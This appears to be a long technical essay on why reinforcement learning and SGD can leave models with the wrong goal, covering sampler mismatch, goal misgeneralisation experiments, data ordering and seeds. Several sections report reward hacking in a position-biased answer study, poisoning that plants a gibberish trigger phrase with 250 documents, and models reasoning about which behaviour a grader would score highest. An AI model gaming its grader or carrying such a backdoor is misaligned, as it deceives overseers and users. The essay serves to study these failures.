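Even a response generated a moment ago may not come from exactly the policy in training. Most systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently. In a 4-bit number format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The difference is larger in mixture-of-experts models, because a small change from rounding can send a token to a different expert.

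Rounding differences can ruin reinforcement learning, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to the source of the samples changing along with the model. In the one-parameter policy with a constant reward, the average update was q − p. Suppose rounding always makes the sampler's q slightly lower than the trainer's p. If the sampler never changed, p would settle at q. But the sampler regularly receives the trainer's new parameters, so q falls too, and p keeps falling even though right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, because a partial response that is likely to reach a right answer still has a positive expected advantage.

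*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) is the cleanest test of whether the mismatch causes real damage. It compares vLLM, a widely used sampler, with a purpose-built sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

| Model and algorithm | Training reward with vLLM | Training reward with the exact sampler |
|---|---|---|
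| Qwen3-30B, REINFORCE | fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | rose to 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | fell from 0.87 to 0.40, later to almost zero | stayed at about 0.93 |

The GRPO result held across three seeds. The usual measures of distance between the new and old policies looked normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Engineers who monitor only those measures would miss the problem, so they also need to log how far the sampler and the trainer disagree on each token.

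Rounding differences don't always do harm. Marek and Ryabinin trained a Qwen3-30B model for 800 steps with a sampler that used coarse 8-bit numbers, and training stayed stable without any correction. When they also stored the sampler's attention memory in 4-bit numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. They suggest that mild mismatch needs more steps to do damage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the vLLM run above began to fail at step 280 with more precise numbers. That run allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones, and small mismatches may accumulate more over longer responses.

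Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Finer rounding.** Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame BF16, the usual 16-bit format, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16 it is about 1.001. They report that switching to FP16 almost eliminates the mismatch and makes training more stable.
- **Importance ratios.** The exact ratio between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities removes the bias but can add a great deal of noise. In one mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured, it made their bound on the variance more than twenty times as large. Most methods therefore cap the ratio, which brings back some bias.
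- **Score centring.** Marek and Ryabinin subtract the average of ∇log π under the sampler from each token's ∇log π, which cancels the drift. With their coarsest sampler, this reached 30% training accuracy, compared with 12% for capped ratios and under 5% for every other method.
- **A lower learning rate.** *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is not a fixed property of the software, because it grows with gradient noise as training proceeds. Lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly lengthen kept its runs stable.

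These results are compatible. The exact sampler shows that removing the mismatch can be enough to prevent a collapse, and smaller steps may prevent one by slowing the feedback between sampler and trainer.

Finer rounding doesn't help when the sampler runs on old parameters, which is common in large systems because some responses take hours to finish. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the sampler only every 64 steps, score centring worked best when combined with importance ratios. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) examines how score centring alone can get worse as samples age.

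### Behaviour that never appears

A behaviour that the policy never produces appears in no batch, so no batch can reward or correct it. If a behaviour has probability p, a group of N independent responses misses it with probability (1 − p)^N. A group of eight misses a 1% behaviour 92% of the time and a 0.1% behaviour 99.2% of the time.

Larger groups help only in part, because the exact policy gradient is also tiny for rare behaviour. In the one-parameter policy with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the gradient is p(1 − p). At a learning rate of 0.1 and without noise, raising p to one half takes about 1,100 steps from 1%, and about 10 million from one in a million. With groups of eight, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies this gradient by at most 2.65. Supervised training on a correct example has a gradient of 1 − p, which is largest when p is small.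 It would need only about 150 steps from one in a million. This is why a few demonstrations can achieve what a very long run of reinforcement learning can't. Davis and Recht note that if neither the base model nor the engineer can generate correct answers, the training can't make progress.

Experiments also suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Dr. GRPO, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. After additional pre-training on mathematical text and worked answers, the same model started at only 0.14% but reached 20.7%. A model with a low starting score can therefore still produce right answers among its samples.

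*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings that reinforcement learning improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but that the base model can solve more problems when both get many attempts. Training seems to have made likely solutions more likely and some rare ones rarer. Once a solution stops appearing in the samples, the reward can no longer directly make it more likely. The solution might still return, because all behaviours share the same parameters, so training on one prompt can change the responses to another.

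A penalty for a harmful action likewise has no direct effect if the policy never takes that action during training, even if it would do so in a situation that training never produces. The video-game agent was never penalised during training for ignoring a coin that wasn't at the end of the level, because that situation never came up.

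## How can every batch be satisfied by the wrong goal?

Random sampling makes the batch gradients average to the gradient of the training objective, but it can't add information that the training data lack. Suppose two parameter settings, w₁ and w₂, give the same output on every training example, but in new situations w₁ does what the designers intended, while w₂ follows a proxy, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Then fᵢ(w₁) = fᵢ(w₂) for every example i, so the training objective and every batch objective have the same value at both settings, and more batches of the same kind wouldn't favour w₁. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma: if a training environment fits two goals equally well, an agent that trains there may end up with the wrong one.

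Two settings of a model's weights can have the same loss even if one is easier for training to reach. For example, suppose a politics classifier has only two inputs, u and v. The input u is 1 if a document is about politics and −1 if it isn't, while v is 3 if the document names politicians and −3 if it doesn't. The classifier's score is au + bv, where a and b are its weights. The correct score is 1 for political documents and −1 for others, and the loss is the squared difference between the classifier's score and the correct one. In the archive, u and v always have the same sign, so the loss on every document is (a + 3b − 1)².

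If both weights start at zero, every batch moves b three times as far as a, and SGD ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Names then supply nine tenths of the score on the archive. A former minister's gardening column has u = −1 and v = 3, so it scores 0.8 and the classifier labels it as politics. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 would also have given zero loss on the archive, and would have classified the column correctly. If a had started at 0.5, the same batches would have led to a = 0.55 and b = 0.15, and the column would have scored −0.1, which is on the correct side of zero. The choice and order of batches don't affect where training ends, because b − 3a keeps its starting value.

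### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on such a tie uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward in every training level. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and this happened with several training seeds.

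A failure meant missing the coin and reaching the end. Since even an agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident, the researchers also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible one. The trained agents failed less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them. (The paper plots the failure rates but gives no percentages in its text.) Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels sharply reduced failures, and larger shares reduced them further.

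The original 100,000 levels already varied widely in layout, which helped the agents learn to handle new levels. But training on them couldn't teach the agents whether to seek the coin or the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

An agent can also rely on a proxy despite some evidence against it in training. In a maze version, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and agents learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner. The agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

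### Monster gridworld

Training can produce the wrong goal even when the right and wrong goals earn slightly different rewards in training. In the monster gridworld of Shah and colleagues, an agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, and a collision between a monster and a shielded agent destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once the monsters are gone.

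One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Two other agents, trained on episodes of 100 and 200 steps, collected fewer shields and more apples. Their results, averaged over 100 test episodes, were almost identical.

The short episodes did contain information that distinguished the goals, since the agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and never for picking up a shield. But over 25 steps, preferring shields reduced its reward only slightly. The longer episodes fixed the failure because they included situations without monsters. More 25-step episodes would mostly have repeated situations that the agent already handled well.

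The 25-step agent's behaviour lay between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields, so saying it had learned one goal or the other would oversimplify the result.

### A language model that always answers A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with GRPO, using three seeds for most models. In one version of the training data the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. The reward was correct in both versions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

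Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% after training with the correct answer in varied positions, and chose A 26% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it scored 31%, close to chance, and chose A 94% of the time. The same change lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 67% to 26% and raised its share of A answers from 33% to 99%. Larger Qwen models were mostly unaffected, with high accuracy and few incorrect A answers.

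The models could still do the mathematics, but sometimes chose the wrong option after reasoning their way to the right answer. In one case, a Qwen2.5 3B model correctly worked out that two juice boxes differed in price by $2 (option D), then chose $3 (option A). Mishra and colleagues call this decoupling, and had another language model judge how often it happened.

| Model | Varied positions | Answer always at A | After 200 further updates with varied positions |
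|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, found decoupling in 19% of the 3B model's answers instead of 66%. But both measures rose well above their level in ordinary training.

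The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, the 1.5B model's share of A answers rose from 27% to 77%. After the further training, two of its three seeds still chose A about 84% of the time on these questions. In another test, the model had to choose whether to earn money by killing people or by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. So the model had learned to prefer a position, almost regardless of the option's content.

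GRPO makes this shortcut hard to correct using the biased data alone, because a group in which every response chooses A gives no signal about correctness. The first stage of training may also have encouraged the shortcut, because it asked for a letter with no reasoning. Mishra and colleagues tested only this one, very strong confound. They didn't vary the share of questions whose correct answer wasn't A, so there is no equivalent of CoinRun's 2% result.

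### What decides between tied goals?

The two-input classifier came to rely on the stronger input unless the starting weights favoured the other. Input strength and starting weights also matter in larger systems, but it can be hard to predict which feature is stronger. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in 108 maze agents trained to reach objects of a particular shape and colour. When these agents met new pairs of objects, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both studies used convolutional networks, a common design for images, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which feature is stronger.

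The agents' choices were still systematic. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object would be more popular in pairs they had held back. The predictions were correct for about 90% of these pairs, even though nothing in training had required consistent preferences.

The starting point matters in reinforcement learning because behaviours that a model already shows often get more reinforcement. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that chooses among several fixed policies. Policy i has probability wᵢ and expected reward rᵢ, and R is the average reward over all the policies. The policy gradient raises the policy's logit at the rate

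wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

For two policies with the same reward r, the logarithm of the ratio w₁/w₂ therefore grows at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r − R). If w₁ starts out larger than w₂, the ratio keeps growing as long as a worse policy keeps R below r.

For example, suppose that a proxy policy starts at 30%, the intended policy at 20%, and a policy that always fails at 50%. The first two both earn a reward of 1. By the time training has reduced the failing policy to 1%, the proxy has about 82% and the intended policy about 17%. The ratio of proxy to intended has grown from 3:2 to almost 5:1, even though both earn the same reward. This calculation uses exact gradients, so unlucky batches didn't cause the change.

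Earlier training can create such a lead. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about how a model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on.

### One deciding example in a thousand

A few examples on which the two goals require different behaviour can be enough to make training favour the intended goal. If one training example in 1,000 is of this kind, a random batch of 128 contains none with probability 0.999¹²⁸, or 88%. These batches don't push the model towards the proxy, because both goals do equally well on them, and the other 12% all push it towards the intended goal.

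Suppose that one document in 1,000 in the two-input classifier example is like the gardening column, where u and v differ. Training starts from the proxy solution, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.01. The average loss is already only 0.003, so training would look finished on a graph of the loss. But the loss on ordinary documents doesn't change as long as a + 3b stays at 1, and each column moves the weights a little further in a direction that keeps it there. After about 8,200 updates, the classifier begins to label the columns correctly, and it eventually reaches a = 1 and b = 0. In the two-parabola example, by contrast, batches A and B pull in opposite directions, and training doesn't settle at the minimum of either batch's loss.

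Training must run long enough for the rare examples to take effect, though. Errors on the ordinary documents halve about every three updates, while errors on the columns take about 9,600 updates to halve. A model trained for only 1,000 updates would still follow names. Weight decay can also pull the model back towards the proxy when the intended solution needs larger weights, as it does here, and a large network might memorise the few exceptions.

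Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a small share of examples that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one may not be enough to rule out the proxy. They measure return on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy that fails only on a share α of the training levels loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy can pass. The theorem establishes that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

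They then varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games, where a mouse looked for cheese or opened chests. The table compares their results for ordinary training with CoinRun.

| Game | Proxy | Share of deciding levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | go right | 2% helped greatly (smallest share tested) |
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
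| Keys and chests | collect keys | about 10% |

One level in 1,000 wasn't enough in any of the three maze games. Much longer training helped in the dish game, which fits the idea that rare examples need time, but the improvement was slight. Part of the difficulty may be specific to reinforcement learning. An agent that heads straight for the corner may never find cheese placed elsewhere, and then even a deciding level gives it no useful reward signal.

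Choosing levels deliberately worked better than drawing them at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. In the corner game, all of these methods succeeded when deciding levels made up 1% of the underlying distribution. But in the game with keys and chests, a method that estimated regret from the agent's past results did worse than random sampling, because the agent had rarely achieved a good result to compare with. When the original distribution contains no deciding levels, a selection method can help only if it can also create them.

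### 250 poisoned documents

Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, also depends on a few examples that the rest of the data does little to counteract. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 weren't enough.

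The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they didn't need more poisoned documents. This is probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so clean batches produce very little gradient that affects what the model writes after it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a run of 447,000 updates, like that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 250 documents could appear in at most 250 batches, or about one in 1,800. Souly and colleagues didn't test models of that size, so we don't know whether 250 documents would be enough.

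Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model, with a different planted behaviour, and varied how the poisoned documents were spread over batches. The attack needed more poisoned documents in total when each affected batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would make sense because several similar documents in one batch contribute to a single update. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

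However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour, at a rate that varied with how the data was mixed. The study didn't test whether the behaviour would survive realistic safety training, and both behaviours it planted in pre-training were simple.

The count of 250 documents and the threshold of 10% of levels are compatible. The planted phrase marks a situation that the model otherwise never sees, so the model can learn a separate response without changing anything else. A maze with the cheese in an unusual place looks much like any other maze, so the agent has to give up a habit that works almost everywhere. A rare example therefore probably has the most effect when the model can easily tell it apart from the rest. But the model can then also learn it more easily as an exception, which would leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

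### Does training on a reward make a model pursue it?

These experiments bear on a dispute about what training does to a model. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. On his account, reward is a number in the update rule. In the policy gradient, R(y)∇log π(y), it determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to response y. The formula does not give the model a concept of reward or a desire for it. The goals the model ends up pursuing depend on which computations were active when it received rewards.

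Ajeya Cotra made an opposing case the same year in *Without specific countermeasures*. Human raters make mistakes, and where they do, a model that aims for high ratings will score better than one that aims for the intended result. Training that selects for high scores should therefore favour the first model, at least once that model understands how its training works. Other critics object that Turner's account fits agents that act on trained habits better than agents that plan. A program that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward, or at least its own prediction of reward, in a fairly literal sense.

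CoinRun supports Turner's claim that optimising a reward doesn't by itself produce an agent that pursues whatever earned the reward. A further test by Langosco and colleagues supports the claim more directly. The critic, PPO's second model, predicted the highest return when the agent stood just before the end wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. A policy that sought the critic's highest predictions should have kept the agent before the wall or brought it back, but the agent carried on through in all 114 cases. The policy and the critic had thus learned different proxies from the same experience. However, PPO's policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so the test provides little evidence about agents that plan with such predictions.

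Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which a partner always showed it. They then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and collected one penalty after another, although its past rewards were among its inputs. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces a reward-seeker. But following the partner had always worked in training, so no batch had given the agent a reason to stop following when it was penalised.

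That limitation applies to all the experiments with correct rewards. Cotra's argument concerns training in which seeking the reward scores higher than doing the intended task, and in CoinRun the two always scored the same. Her side can accept that training doesn't choose between goals that score equally, and Turner's side can accept that examples on which the goals score differently change behaviour, as they did when 2% of the coins were moved. Their main disagreement is about what happens when a policy that reasons about its own scoring has an advantage on many different tasks.

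Barzdukas and colleagues showed that selection by reward can produce a model that does not pursue reward in general. They first trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, about equally often. Alice answered questions marked "A" correctly and refused those marked "B", while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions marked "A" then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions marked "B", accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model refused them, even though correct answers would have earned the same kind of reward. The set-up was deliberately artificial, since the researchers had trained the refusals in beforehand and neither character answered both kinds of question.

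Evidence for the other side would have to come from models that can represent their own scoring. Barzdukas and colleagues cite recent reports of language models that reason about whether they are in training or an evaluation, and about which behaviour a likely grader would score highest. If such reasoning leads to higher scores, training can reinforce it, as Cotra's argument requires. The reasoning still wouldn't show whether the model values the score for its own sake, because a model could study its grader to protect some other goal.

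## Can the order of the batches decide which goal is learned?

When two goals fit the training data equally well, something other than the loss determines which one is learned. Feature strength and initial parameters can both do this, and the order of the batches might too. Order made no difference in the two-input politics classifier, and the same holds for any linear model with a squared loss that can fit all its training examples. Each update moves the weights only in directions given by the inputs, and from a given starting point such moves can reach only one perfect fit. Neural networks aren't linear, so the question is still open for them.

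### How order can break a tie

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, which starts at 0. At x = 1 the model follows the intended rule, and at x = −1 it follows a proxy. Both rules fit all the data, so two batches, C and D, have zero loss at both points. Between the two points, their losses are

batch C: ½(1 − x²)²(1 − 0.5x)

batch D: ½(1 − x²)²(1 + 0.5x).

The average of the two losses is ½(1 − x²)², which has a peak at x = 0 and falls equally on both sides. At the peak, C's slope is −0.25 and D's is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on C moves x to 0.025. A step on D then moves it back only to 0.005, because the average loss slopes down to the right at 0.025. If C and D keep alternating, x reaches 0.14 after 13 steps and later settles at 1. If D goes first instead, x settles at −1. Both runs end with zero loss on both batches, so later batches don't move x.

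Near the peak, each step multiplies x by about 1.2 and adds or subtracts 0.025, so later steps amplify the effect of earlier ones. The first batch affects x about six times as much as the eleventh. In the two-parabola example, later steps instead erased the effect of earlier ones, because the loss curves upwards everywhere.

A run that starts with x between −0.117 and 0.117 can end at either rule, depending on the order of the batches. Once x is above 0.117, even batch D moves it to the right, and once x is below −0.117, even batch C moves it to the left, so the order can no longer change which rule the run reaches.

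### Changing only the order

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets, varying data order and initial parameters separately. All the strings that the models had to accept contained equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, like (()), while all those they had to reject contained unequal numbers. A model could therefore get everything right by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. To tell which rule a model had learned, the researchers used 1,000 strings such as ))((, which the counting rule accepts because the numbers are equal and the nesting rule rejects.

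Li and colleagues trained 18 versions of the model, which differed in depth, number of attention heads and amount of weight decay. They trained each version with every combination of five sets of initial parameters and three data orders. All runs went through the same 200,000 strings five times, so the data orders differed only in the sequence of examples. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training, but the models differed widely on the badly nested ones.

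| Layers | Accepted every badly nested string | Rejected at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 of 90 models | none |
| 2 | none | 15 of 90 models |
| 3 | 5 of 90 models | 13 of 90 models |

The other 176 models gave mixed answers. Depth and weight decay had the clearest effects on which rule a model learned. Among models of the same design, data order and initial parameters mattered about equally. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy on the badly nested strings varied across three data orders and across three sets of initial parameters. It often varied by 10 percentage points or more, and changing either factor alone could produce a difference of more than 90 points.

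Earlier evidence comes from image models. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. The models started from the same weights, pre-trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions, so according to the researchers, the only randomness came from how examples were grouped into batches.

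They trained five vision transformers on squiggles and tested them on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Most scored nearly 100% on all three, but one did much worse on all of them. Two of five ResNet-50 models trained on handwritten characters also did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar types of image. No other combination of model and training images showed such a clear split on all three tests, and with only five runs per combination, the share of bad runs is very uncertain. Each run had only about 3,500 updates, so order could matter even in a short fine-tuning run.

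The bracket models learned different rules for classifying strings. Both rules worked perfectly in training, and only unfamiliar inputs revealed which one a model used, so the task has the structure of goal misgeneralisation even though the rules aren't goals in the usual sense. The image experiment wasn't about goals in that sense either, because the models that did badly had failed to learn a general skill.

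### Order and initial parameters together

Even if order and initial parameters both matter, an experiment with more runs suggests that reusing a good order or a good set of initial parameters wouldn't work. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never gave a city's coordinates, so a model could learn where the cities were only by combining many statements.

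Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on the new task of giving the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The pre-training losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band. Their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Only 15 models scored 0.30 or more, and choosing by pre-training loss would hardly have helped to find them, since only two were among the 27 models with the lowest losses.

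In these runs, one seed set both the initial parameters and the data order. To separate their effects, Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined each seed's initial parameters with every other seed's data order, which required 90 further pre-training runs. The best of the ten original runs had scored 0.41. Its initial parameters averaged 0.15 with the other nine data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other nine sets of initial parameters. One new combination scored 0.36, higher than the original runs of the two seeds it came from, which scored 0.30 and 0.25.

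Across the ten seeds, a seed's original score had almost no correlation with how well its initial parameters did under other orders (−0.12) or how well its order did with other initial parameters (0.02). Ten seeds are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Yang and Park also trained each combination only once, so some of the variation might come from tiny numerical differences that would appear even between repeats of the same combination.

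The example with batches C and D is too simple to produce this result. In that example, C always pushes x towards 1, so an order that begins with several C batches favours the intended rule from any starting point where order matters. In a network, the effect of a batch depends on all the current parameters, and a batch that moves one training run towards a good solution may move another away from it. This is consistent with the bracket experiment, which showed that changing the order alone can change the outcome but did not show that some orders are better in general.

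The order of the fine-tuning data mattered much less than the pre-training seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their models with 14 different data orders each, and about 90% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between the pre-trained models. They chose those seven to cover the whole range, but the share was still 74% in a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning seeds each. Order mattered more for models of middling quality, one of which scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31. It could apparently decide the outcome for these models, as it can for a run that starts near the peak in the example.

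### Do different seeds produce different goals?

The best evidence about goals themselves comes from reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze so that training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained over 1,000 agents (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

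The first experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their training seed. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went for the line while others went for the gem. Agents in both groups typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so the same training procedure had produced competent agents with opposite preferences.

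The explanation involves how the agents receive images, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one and get the same reward. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red finds only the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green can see both objects and may choose the one with the familiar shape. An apparent preference for shape or colour therefore depends largely on an arbitrary choice of grid. This is only part of the explanation, because an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

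Some preferences were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

These runs don't isolate the effect of batch order, because the seed set both the initial weights and the mazes in which the agents trained. Fixing the mazes wouldn't fully solve the problem. An agent's moves determine what it sees, so two agents with different initial weights would soon have different training data even in the same mazes. The experiment does show that chance events in training can affect which goal an agent learns when several goals earn the same reward, but how much of this is due to batch order is unknown.

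### Successive goals are different from reshuffled batches

Developers also choose an order on a larger scale when they train a model in stages. Reshuffling changes which examples come first, but the early and late parts of a run still have roughly the same mix of data. A new training stage changes the mix for as long as the stage lasts. Evidence that the order of stages matters therefore doesn't show that the order of shuffled batches does.

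Brown and Young trained 96 of their 108 maze agents in two stages, first for 3 million steps to reach one object and then for another 3 million to reach a different one. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, the agents were often still attracted to features of the first goal, even if the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

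A simple model reproduces these effects. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises those weights by equal amounts until the object's value reaches a target, and then stops. (In Brown and Young's full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another.) With a target of 1 and all weights starting at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 0.5 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and diamond.

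| Training sequence | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, an agent would prefer the shape it was trained on first, which is the cross in the first training history and the diamond in the second. If the second goal had been a blue diamond, the two goals would have shared no feature, so every feature weight would have been 0.5 and the order wouldn't have mattered.

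The model explains the advantage of early training much as the two-batch example does. Learning stops once the current goal is attractive enough, and nothing in the second stage lowers the weight of a feature that doesn't appear there. Sorted batches gave the opposite result in the two-parabola example because the best value of x was different for batches A and B. Later training therefore overwrites earlier learning where the two conflict, but may otherwise leave it unchanged.

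Across all the agents, the order of the stages had only a small effect. Brown and Young extended the set to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze, and compared several versions of their model with the agents' actual choices. The full model had an error of 0.151, a version that ignored the order of the stages had 0.153, and a version that used only the final stage had 0.204. An agent's earlier training therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the goals usually mattered less. Each agent had only one seed, so some differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

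The effects of early training can also persist when later data give a reason to change. Yang and Park pre-trained some models on data in which no statement connected a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, which never properly merged even after further training on statements that did connect the two groups. After fine-tuning on the angle task, none of 25 runs scored above 0.205, the threshold Yang and Park set for evidence of generalisation.

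### How early does a run commit?

Together, these results suggest why runs with equal losses behave differently on new inputs. Early in training, small differences between batches push the parameters towards one of several solutions that would all fit the data. Later batches improve that solution because it is the nearest one, and once it fits them, they do not push the parameters towards a different one.

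Some of the evidence on timing supports this. In Yang and Park's runs, the internal maps of the cities looked clearly different early in pre-training, and the differences persisted. They also fine-tuned 266 models from the point where each first reached the same loss. The resulting accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy after full pre-training. However, the fastest run reached that loss only after 230,000 of 656,000 steps, so this comparison shows that the ranking was stable later in training, but not that the first few thousand batches had decided it. Kwok and colleagues found that changes to a single weight mattered far more at the very start than shortly afterwards, which points to an earlier time, but they didn't test for different goals.

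The bracket models show how a rule learned early can survive unnoticed. Of the 30 one-layer models without weight decay, 18 classified the badly nested strings by their first bracket alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that a model should reject. Other one-layer models seemed to go through a similar phase before they settled on counting, so Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training. The models had learned to override it on familiar strings, but no batch had trained them to do so on strings with equal numbers of brackets and bad nesting. All the one-layer models with weight decay learned to count, which suggests that a steady pressure towards smaller weights can remove such leftovers.

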